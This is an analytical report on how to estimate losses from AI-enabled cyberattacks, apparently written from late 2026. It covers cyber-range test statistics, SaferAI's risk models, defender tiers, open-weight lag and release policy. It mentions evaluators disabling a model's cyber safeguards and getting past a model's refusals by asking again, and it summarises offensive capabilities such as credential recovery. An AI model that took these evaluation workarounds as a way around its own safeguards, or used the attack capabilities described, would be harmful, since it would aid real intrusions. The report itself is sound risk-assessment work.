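A test on a cyber range can inform the success rate and none of the other inputs. It also says less about the success rate than the score suggests. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened range, Zero Energy, in 12 of 12 runs. If *p* is the model's true success rate on that network, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *p*¹². The exact two-sided 95% interval excludes values of *p* that would make this chance smaller than 2.5%, so its lower end is

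*p* = 0.025^(1/12) = 74%

The runs are therefore compatible with a model that fails about one time in four.

That interval describes only one network. Suppose the model always succeeds on the 60% of hardened networks that share a common weakness and always fails on the other 40%, so the tier's success rate is 60%. A tester who builds one network and runs the model 12 times will see either 12 successes, with an interval of 74–100%, or none, with an interval of 0–26%. Neither interval contains the true rate, and more runs on the same network would narrow the interval towards 100% or 0%.

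In an estimate of the share of hardened networks the model can beat, one network counts as one observation. By the same calculation, one success in one trial is compatible with a share as low as 2.5%. That figure also assumes the network was drawn at random from the tier, but AISI designed Zero Energy for the purpose. An assessor would learn much more from 12 runs on 12 different networks than from 12 runs on one, though building a network takes far longer than running a model on it.

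Failures are hard to interpret for the same reason. If a model failed in 12 of 12 runs against a staffed network, its true success rate there could still be 26%. In the worked example, that rate would mean losses of about £265bn in the staffed tier alone. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 370 runs without a success. At Zero Energy's median cost, the computing for those runs would cost only about $62,000. But at its median time of 15.4 hours, running them back to back would occupy a real security team for nearly eight months, and the team would probably get better at spotting the model during that time.

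The assessor must also multiply a score from inside a network by the chance of initial access.

### Bounding a tier that nobody has tested

A staffed network is a hardened network with a team added. If the team can only hinder the attacker, the same attacker will succeed against staffed networks at most as often as against hardened ones. In the worked example, the hardened tier's 10% success rate caps the staffed tier at 10%, which gives the upper total of £106.2bn. A tier between two tested ones has both a lower and an upper limit. The success rate in the basic tier should be between 10% and 60%, and its yearly loss between £0.2bn and £1.2bn.

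This bound is useless when the attacker nearly always beats the weaker tier. Capping the success rate against the staffed tier at 100% would allow £1 trillion in yearly losses. The Astra models came close to that situation in their only hardened test, though they started with access to internal services. Real losses can sometimes provide a tighter limit. If criminals have used a model widely for a year and staffed organisations have lost £5bn, the success rate can't have been near 100% unless there were very few attempts. This check isn't possible for an unreleased model.

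The bound can also be wrong, because an extra defence sometimes gives the attacker a new route. In the experiments by Balassone and colleagues, attackers took over the defender's management tool.

Real staffed organisations also differ from hardened ones in ways unrelated to the team. They tend to be larger, with more suppliers and more forgotten servers. A tester who adds analysts to an existing range keeps these factors constant, but they vary between an engineering company and a bank. The attackers differ too. A state hacking group that spends months on a bank may succeed more often than a criminal who spends an afternoon on the engineering company, even if the bank is better defended. The bound applies only when the same attacker makes the same effort.

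### How published models treat the target

Three of the four works in this part come from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, and share a lead author, so they are not independent. The nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) are the closest to the formula above. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. Attackers × attempts per attacker equals organisations × attempts per organisation, because both give the total number of attempts.

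Each model covers one type of attacker, target and method, such as a ten-person criminal group using ransomware on a small company. The researchers split the attack into steps, all of which the attacker has to complete, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the one before. Small gains therefore compound, as do errors in the estimates. With five steps at 70% each, an attack succeeds 17% of the time, and if AI raises every step to 80%, it succeeds 33% of the time.

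The researchers first estimated the values in each model for a world without useful AI, using past incidents and industry data. They then asked how those values would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve certain tasks from two public benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated these changes for the model of ransomware against small companies. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates in the role of five different experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. A simulation then drew thousands of combinations of the estimates to produce a range of yearly losses.

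Murray and colleagues set the level of defence through the choice of target, not as a separate input. Their summaries give this level for five of the nine models.

| Scenario | Target | Stated level of defence |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing and selling credentials | Companies with 50–250 employees | MIL1, with MIL2 in some areas |
| Ransomware, small target | Companies with 75–250 employees | MIL1, with MIL2 in some areas |
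| Ransomware, large target | Companies with hundreds to a few thousand employees | MIL2, with MIL3 in some areas |
| Sabotage, small target | Regional electricity distributor | About SL3 or just below |
| Sabotage, large target | Major electricity company | Upper SL3 or lower SL4 |
| Phishing, data theft, denial of service, espionage | Various, from small firms to a large weapons contractor | None |

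The MIL levels come from a maturity scale published by the US Department of Energy, and the SL levels from the research institute RAND. The summaries leave out whether anyone monitors these networks around the clock, so a reader can't confidently place the targets in defender tiers. The description of the regional distributor, "compliant on paper but vulnerable in reality", does distinguish declared defences from working ones.

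The researchers decided against modelling one specific network for each type of target. They argued that a single network can't represent the variety within the type, that data on specific set-ups are scarce, and that the experts would have had to supply too many estimates. Asking for an average over all similar targets avoids the single-draw problem that affects Zero Energy. But each expert then has to imagine the mixture of defences, and two experts may imagine different mixtures.

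With the AI systems of late 2025, estimated losses rose above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine models, with the largest rise in the phishing model. With AI that could reliably solve every benchmark task, they rose considerably further. AI has improved a great deal since, so the second setting is probably closer to the present. Losses fell in the models of espionage and of ransomware against large companies. The language model's stated rationale was that current AI tools would hinder a skilled attacker. Its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the averages. The narrower ranges are a side effect of the method, so the falls are weak evidence that AI fails to help against well-defended targets.

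Two pairs of models were meant to show whether AI brings better-defended targets within reach. For ransomware, the number of attackers and successful attacks rose much more at small companies than at large ones. For sabotage, more attackers turned to the large electricity company, but successes rose less there than at the small one. This resembles the ARTEX campaigns, where AI multiplied attempts more clearly than it improved success. But the comparison relies heavily on the language model's estimates, which seem least reliable for well-defended targets.

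The human and simulated experts can be compared on one risk model, which covers a ransomware attack on small companies. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's. Estimates of probabilities can differ only so much because they can't exceed 100%, but the number of attacks and the damage have no such limit. A laboratory test can reduce uncertainty about whether an attack succeeds, but these results suggest that much of the disagreement is about inputs that such tests can't measure.

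An earlier pilot asked for estimates without specifying the level of defence. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) described a criminal group that attacks a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Experts estimated the chance that the group completes one step, creating and deploying working malware. The researchers gave them a starting figure of 25% without AI. The estimates rose to 30–35% with the models of the time, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve all of Cybench.

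Seven experts answered every question in the two-hour workshop, and the researchers excluded two who had misread the questions. The other five split into two groups. On the fourth of five tasks, three gave estimates of 55–60% and two gave 33%. They mainly disagreed about whether solving security puzzles shows that a model can help with real malware, which is a messier job. Defences also affected their reasoning. One expert held his estimate down because the model wouldn't help malware get past EDR. Another participant asked, "What level of defense is assumed?" The scenario had specified the company's size but not its defences, and Murray and colleagues concluded that future scenarios need to describe defences in more detail.

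Google DeepMind's framework estimates the time, money and skill an attack requires, instead of the victim's losses. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12,000 cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks, and chose seven typical kinds of attack. For each kind, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, money or skill. If writing the exploit takes 40% of the effort and AI halves it, the whole attack takes 20% less effort. Even if AI entirely removes a stage that took 5% of the effort, the saving is only 5%.

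Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest, and did better at avoiding detection (40%) than at exploiting flaws (6%). The model is now old, so the scores matter less than the approach. They propose measuring a defence by how much it raises the attacker's costs. This could help estimate the number of attempts in the formula, because cheaper attacks make more targets worth attacking. The tiers are still needed, because the same stage of an attack costs more at a bank than at an accounting firm, and the framework doesn't give separate costs for the two.

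### Rare and simultaneous losses

An average loss per success can conceal a few enormous losses. In the worked example, 200 attacks a year succeed against staffed organisations at an average of £50m. Suppose that 199 out of every 200 cost £10m and one costs £8bn. The average is still £50m. A researcher who studies 50 past incidents has a 78% chance of seeing none of the £8bn kind:

0.995⁵⁰ = 78%

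That researcher would put the average at £10m and the tier's yearly loss at £2bn, a fifth of the true figure.

SaferAI's models probably have this weakness. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Experts give a best guess and a range for the average value of each input, and the range reflects their uncertainty about that average, not the variation between incidents. Murray and colleagues expect the result to be too low where rare, extreme losses matter, and recommend modelling those losses separately. The simulation also uses distributions with a fixed maximum, so it can never draw a larger loss.

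For such losses, the probability of exceeding a given amount is often more useful than an average. If the 200 successes are independent, about 63% of years include at least one £8bn attack and 37% include none, so the expected loss of £10bn does not describe a typical year. A government that wants to know whether its emergency funds would suffice needs to know how likely a year's losses are to exceed them.

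Simultaneous breaches make bad years worse without changing the expected number of victims, as in the earlier example of 100 banks that share a supplier. But losses can grow faster than the number of victims. Suppose an attack on one hospital costs only £2m because nearby hospitals take its patients. Ten such attacks in different months cost £20m. If all ten happen on the same day, the patients have nowhere to go, specialists who restore systems can help only some of the victims, and each hospital might lose £10m, for a total of £100m. The formula uses a constant loss per success, so with £2m per attack it would underestimate the total by £80m.

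An assessor can treat large failures that affect many organisations at once as separate scenarios. For example, a 2% yearly chance that a flaw in one widely used product causes £100bn of damage adds £2bn to the expected annual loss. The tier figures must then exclude those attacks to avoid counting them twice. Tiers are also a poor guide to such events, which can hit well-defended and badly defended organisations alike.

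The number of attempts and the success rate can also be correlated, because more criminals will want to use a model that turns out to be very good at breaking in. Suppose there are two equally likely outcomes, 20,000 attempts with 2% success and 10,000 attempts with 0.5% success. The expected number of victims is 225, the average of 400 and 50. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives only about 188. SaferAI's method doesn't model the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, a simplification that Murray and colleagues acknowledge.

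### Harms that money measures badly

SaferAI's nine models measure all harm in dollars so that the results are comparable, although Murray and colleagues note that cyberattacks can also cause psychological and physical harm and even deaths. Dollars measure the harm reasonably well when a factory can't ship its goods, but badly in the espionage scenario, where the attacker steals missile designs and the damage may appear years later in a war, or never.

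Some of the money that victims lose is also not a loss to society. When a hacked shop's customers buy from a competitor instead, the competitor gains most of the sales the shop lost. A ransom moves money from the victim to a criminal, which is bad mainly because it pays for further attacks. But a victim's accounts leave out much of the harm to other people. For example, no insurance claim includes the harm to patients who lost appointments because of the attack on Synnovis. Loss per success should therefore mean the loss to everyone affected, though this is harder to determine than the victim's loss.

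Measuring risk by total losses in pounds also gives little weight to people with little money. A £10,000 loss that a bank would hardly notice may close a family firm. In the worked example, the unmonitored tier has 1.3% of the losses but 70% of the victims, so a policymaker who cares about the number of firms in trouble would almost reverse the ranking of tiers by losses.

The simplest remedy is to run the same formula several times with different units, such as pounds, deaths, cancelled operations and people whose records were stolen, and report the results side by side. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly counts deaths and financial damage as separate ways for harm to qualify as severe. Putting a price on a death would produce a single total, but the choice of price might affect that total more than anything the testers measured.

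### Are such figures falsely precise?

A critic could object that the estimate is the product of four guesses but looks like a measurement. The worked example gives £16.21bn, but changing one poorly known input can move the result anywhere between £6bn and £106bn, and readers tend to remember the single figure rather than the range. The problem is worse for AI than for older technologies because attackers hide failures, victims hide losses, and both change their behaviour from year to year.

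SaferAI's researchers accept much of this. Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they argue that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. If one expert puts the staffed success rate at 1% and another puts it at 10%, they know what to test next, whereas they might both have called the risk "significant" without noticing that they meant very different things. The researchers also cite nuclear power and aviation, which moved from verbal to numerical risk assessment over several decades. American aviation rules now require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

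In the method paper, Murray and colleagues add that numerical estimates can be proved wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply damage by ten and the yearly figures don't change, something in the model needs correcting. To test the review process, they secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for those three, and the expert objected to all of them. So at least one expert could tell a plausible number from an implausible one, though the result would be more convincing with more reviewers and subtler alterations.

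The argument about disagreement is the better of the two because it holds even if every number is wrong, provided that the assessor publishes the inputs along with the total. The argument about proving numbers wrong is weaker because ransom payments and recovery costs vary greatly from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, and once attackers everywhere use AI, nobody can observe the losses that would have occurred without it. A tenfold increase in losses would be obvious, but a 50% rise might not be. Aviation is also an imperfect precedent, since engineers can test parts until they fail and airlines fly millions of hours a year, while tests against a staffed network have barely begun.

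SaferAI reports losses as multiples of a baseline, partly because some errors affect comparisons less than totals. In the worked example, losses with the model are 1.9 times those without it. If the true loss per success in the staffed tier is £100m instead of £50m, the total with the model rises from £16.2bn to £26.2bn, but the multiple only falls to 1.8, because the error affects losses both with and without the model. Using a multiple doesn't reduce the effect of an error in the success rate with the model. If that rate were 10% in the staffed tier instead of 1%, the multiple would be 12.6.

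## Which tier should an assessment assume for which decision?

An assessment is most useful when it tests the tier at which the result could change the decision. Many decisions about an AI model can be made without an estimate of total harm. An accounting firm considering better patching needs to know whether that would stop the model, and a developer deciding how closely to monitor its users needs to know what the model can do that freely available ones can't.

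An assessor could instead follow one general policy every time. The four policies compared here are a way to sort the options, not the declared positions of particular organisations.

### Assume the weakest common tier

The weakest common tier is the unmonitored one, which contains at least 20% of the UK's micro and small businesses if their survey answers are accurate. It is the easiest to simulate, and a model's failure there is the most reassuring, because a model that can't take over a network with old software and no monitoring is unlikely to take over a better-defended one.

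The main objection to using undefended ranges is that the strongest models no longer fail them. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's undefended range, The Last Ones, in April 2026, and a test that all the leading models pass can't help anyone choose between them.

But attackers also use less capable models than the leading ones. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Testing models like this against the weakest tier is still informative, and it is a cheap first filter.

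### Assume a typical enterprise

People who hear that a model can "break into companies" probably imagine an ordinary company. An assessor who tests the model on an ordinary network tells them what they wanted to know, and avoids the complaint that the target was unusually weak or strong.

However, "typical" has several meanings. The typical UK business with employees is a micro firm, but the typical employee may well work somewhere larger and better defended. An average can also fail to describe any organisation, as in a mix of accounting firms and banks where none faces the average risk.

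An assessor can reduce this problem by choosing a narrower population. For example, an expert could describe a typical regional electricity distributor in enough detail for someone to build it. The policy can therefore work for a regulator of one sector, but a national assessment would still lack a typical target.

### Assume only hardened or staffed targets

OpenAI's Critical threshold comes close to this policy, because part of it requires success against "hardened targets". The best argument for the policy is that withholding a new model does little for unmonitored firms if criminals can already take them over with other tools. Withholding the first model that beats well-defended networks could prevent much larger losses. Harder targets also still reveal differences between strong models, as Zero Energy did between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models.

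Testing only against strong defences can give false reassurance, because a model that fails against a bank may still do great damage elsewhere. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports that the NCSC's latest annual review, which covers 337 incidents, found that most successful attacks still exploit familiar weaknesses. Even state-linked intruders often used flaws that the victim could have patched.

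Those victims would be just as exposed without the new model only if the tools attackers already have are about as good. Kimi K3's one success in 10 came two months after Mythos Preview had reached six in 10 on the same range. While such a gap lasts, an assessor who tests only strong targets will miss the risk a new model can add in the weakest tier.

### Test several tiers and report each

If an assessment reports a result for each tier, a small firm and a bank can both use it without having to accept the assessor's weighting of the tiers. The assessor also doesn't need to guess how a result in one tier carries over to another.

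The objection is that this takes too long. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from an American think tank, supports a 30-day government review of new frontier models before release, as outlined in an executive order of June 2026. A human security team can defend against only a few attacks at a time. If it faced one run after another at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, 30 days would allow 46 runs. Even if the model failed in all of them, its true success rate could still be nearly 8%:

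1 − 0.025^(1/46) = 7.7%

An assessor rarely needs to test all four tiers and can start with the hardened one. If a model reliably succeeds there, it would probably succeed against the two weaker tiers too, so the next test should have a team on duty. If it fails, the next test should use the unmonitored tier. This approach can mislead if the hardened range has a gap that weaker networks lack, such as Zero Energy's old patches.

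Reporting several tiers is the best of the four policies for a published assessment. But it also lets a developer emphasise whichever result suits it, so the assessor should state before testing which tier will determine the decision.

### Matching the tier to the decision

In the table, a hosted model is one that runs only on computers the developer controls or has approved. The tier choices are judgements based on the state of models and defences in late 2026.

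| Decision | Deciding tier | Result that would change the decision | When misuse could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a hosted model | Staffed | Repeated success would justify holding back general release, because even a good security team couldn't be relied on if the safeguards failed | From release until withdrawal |
| Setting its safeguards | Hardened | Success that no open-weight model can match would justify identity checks and closer monitoring of users | From release until withdrawal |
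| Releasing open weights | Unmonitored | A much higher success rate than existing open-weight models would justify withholding the weights | From release, indefinitely |
| Advising small firms | Basic | If attacks succeed about as often as in the unmonitored tier, firms need more than basic controls | Now, and after each stronger open-weight release |
| Planning for critical services | Staffed | Repeated success would mean preparing to run the service with its network down | Over several years |

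The first two decisions use different tiers because safeguards are the milder remedy. A developer whose model succeeds against a hardened network can restrict who may use it for security work. If those restrictions fail, much less protection remains when the model can also succeed against staffed networks.

A developer that releases open weights cannot rely on restrictions to limit misuse, so the release decision should depend on the weakest tier of defences. Once attackers can download several models that reliably beat unmonitored networks, another adds little risk to those networks, and the decision should depend on the next tier up. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy report on open-weight AI, proposes that developers base how openly they release a model on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk". That context includes the defences of likely victims and the models attackers already have.

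For small firms, the useful comparison is between the unmonitored and basic tiers. If a model succeeds in 80% of attempts on unmonitored firms and 20% on those with basic controls, routine patching and a second login factor prevent three-quarters of the successes. If the second figure is 75%, a small firm might do better to spend its money on hired monitoring. None of the main test networks represents the basic tier, so the evidence for basic controls still comes mostly from incidents rather than tests of AI.

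Planners of critical services should use the staffed result only for networks shown to have a working team. For the others, including government systems where reviewers found weak monitoring, the hardened tier or a lower one is more realistic. The UK's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury have already told banks and other regulated firms to plan for frontier AI. Their statement asks firms to take account of systems that vendors no longer support and to consider whether they have appropriate insurance.

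### How far behind are open-weight models?

A test measures a model against the defences of one date, but misuse may come later. Attackers who can get round a hosted model's safeguards, which CSIS warns are fallible, can misuse the model as soon as the developer releases it. Other attackers have to wait for an open-weight model of similar skill. Today's result for a leading hosted model is therefore also a rough forecast of what anyone will be able to do later, against whatever defences exist then.

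In his response to Zero Energy, the NCSC's Peter Haigh cited AISI as reporting that open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 6 months. According to Help Net Security, he concluded that open models will probably match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. Other estimates are similar.

| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Internal cyber tests | 6–10 months |
| AISI's earlier trends report | External data | 4–8 months |
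| Andrew Strait of AISI, June 2026 | An official's judgement | 5–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tests of two open-weight models | 4–7 months |
| NCSC, December 2026 | AISI reporting | 4–6 months |

The second row comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and the third from Figueiredo (2026). Every row comes from AISI or relies on it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. CSIS estimates that China either already has capabilities like those of Mythos Preview or will develop them in slightly less than a year. That estimate covers only one country's access, and a Chinese developer might not release its best model's weights.

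*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from AISI, has the most detailed measurements. On 70 short cyber tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it tested fewer ranges than tasks. It also warns that these results don't predict whether open models will reproduce the larger jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

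Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July 2026, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed The Last Ones about three months after AISI reported the first success by any model. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it produced no full exploits in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while leading American models produced 20. The lag behind leading models may therefore be short for attacks on weakly defended networks and longer for attacks that require new exploits, so an assessor should estimate it separately for each tier.

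If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, one would match GPT-6 Astra, which dates from early September 2026, between January and early April 2027. A match for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Diario TI reports came out in mid-November, would arrive between mid-March and mid-June. AISI measured this lag on weaker models, so the range could easily be wrong for models this strong.

An open-weight equivalent changes the cost of an attack as well as access. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro is less capable on that range, but at that price an attacker can afford many more failed runs. The model occasionally refused AISI's shorter tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

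### Which defences will have improved by then?

Four to seven months is enough time to switch on automatic updates, but not to replace most old systems. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the UK, US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have called for faster patching, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*. But the most recent measurements, from Verizon's scans, show that organisations completely fixed a smaller share of known exploited flaws in 2025 than a year earlier, and that a complete fix typically took about six weeks.

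AI may help most by finding flaws before attackers do. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two UK government pilots have used frontier models to help identify and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government systems. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, the NCSC's Chichester says that some of the flaws found in government would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. When a software vendor uses AI to find and fix flaws in its own product, even a 12-person firm using that product benefits, provided its computers install the update. A firm that patches late may be worse off, because attackers can study each fix to learn what it repairs.

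Better monitoring will probably spread less evenly. According to techUK, the NCSC expects AI to do most for the defences of organisations with large budgets, while those with little money and old systems would fall behind and attract more attackers. The agency's technical director for the security of AI research told Powell that this divide is the biggest emerging risk. Both are expert judgements given without adoption rates for small and large firms, but they are plausible because the average small business spends far less on security than one analyst costs. AI could narrow the divide if it makes outsourced monitoring cheap enough for such firms, but CSIS finds that the strongest results for AI defence still come from pilots and controlled settings.

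Government help for the smallest firms is modest relative to their number. In November 2026 the UK announced a £2.4 million fund that takes 75% off the price of a new Cyber Essentials certificate. At an assumed discount of £240 per firm, the fund would cover 10,000 firms, or 0.7% of UK businesses with employees. The government is also spending £60 million on the first phase of a national Cyber Shield and £70 million on a centre that will look for vulnerabilities in infrastructure and the wider economy, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Both programmes are new, so an assessor shouldn't assume they will have changed many networks by mid-2027.

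A forecast for that date should therefore assume that the unmonitored tier will be about as large and as weak as it is now. The staffed tier is harder to predict. Some teams will use AI to detect intruders sooner, so a forecast could include one scenario with today's detection times and another with faster ones.

### When every leading model beats a tier

A test is saturated when the models being compared all score close to the maximum, so it can't rank them. AISI's shorter cyber tasks are already saturated. AISI uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes with a given reliability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*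 (2026), removing the limit would raise success rates so much that AISI could no longer calculate a horizon reliably.

Harder tests may not stay hard for long either. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models then exceeded that trend. Zero Energy took five months to build, long enough for the horizon to double. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, written before the Astra models, reported that no model tested had solved its new suite of attack scenarios. GPT-6 Astra now averages 59% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's current suite of long operations.

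A saturated tier still describes a real risk. An unmonitored firm is in more danger when every leading model can take it over than when only one can, even though the test no longer separates those models. The test may still be useful for comparing other models. The Last Ones is no longer hard for the best hosted models, but in July it still showed that Kimi K3 was much less reliable than Mythos Preview.

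Success rates can also hide progress. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, but the newer one typically needed less than half the time and money. The lower cost makes more targets worth attacking, and the faster attacks give defenders less time to respond. Once success rates reach 100%, an assessor should keep reporting time and cost and add a harder tier to compare the strongest models.

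### A model statement of assumed defences

Besides the six conditions that describe the test network, an assessment should name the decision it serves and the date when its assumptions need review. Haigh advises organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, so a review after six months is reasonable. For a test like Zero Energy, the statement could read:

> This assessment assumes the hardened tier as of November 2026 and is meant to inform the choice of safeguards. The test network had separate account systems for corporate, management and research use, and its endpoint protection could act automatically. Its patches were at least ten weeks old, and Credential Guard was off. Nobody monitored alerts, so automatic blocking was the only consequence the model could face for triggering one. The model started with a route to internal services but no login.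 The test did not cover initial access, cloud services or a response by a security team. We will review these assumptions in May 2027, or sooner if an open-weight model matches the result.

The finding itself can then fit in one sentence:

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra recovered the stored form of the research domain's administrator password in all 12 runs on one simulated hardened network. Its cyber safeguards were disabled, it started with a route to internal services, and no security team was defending the network.
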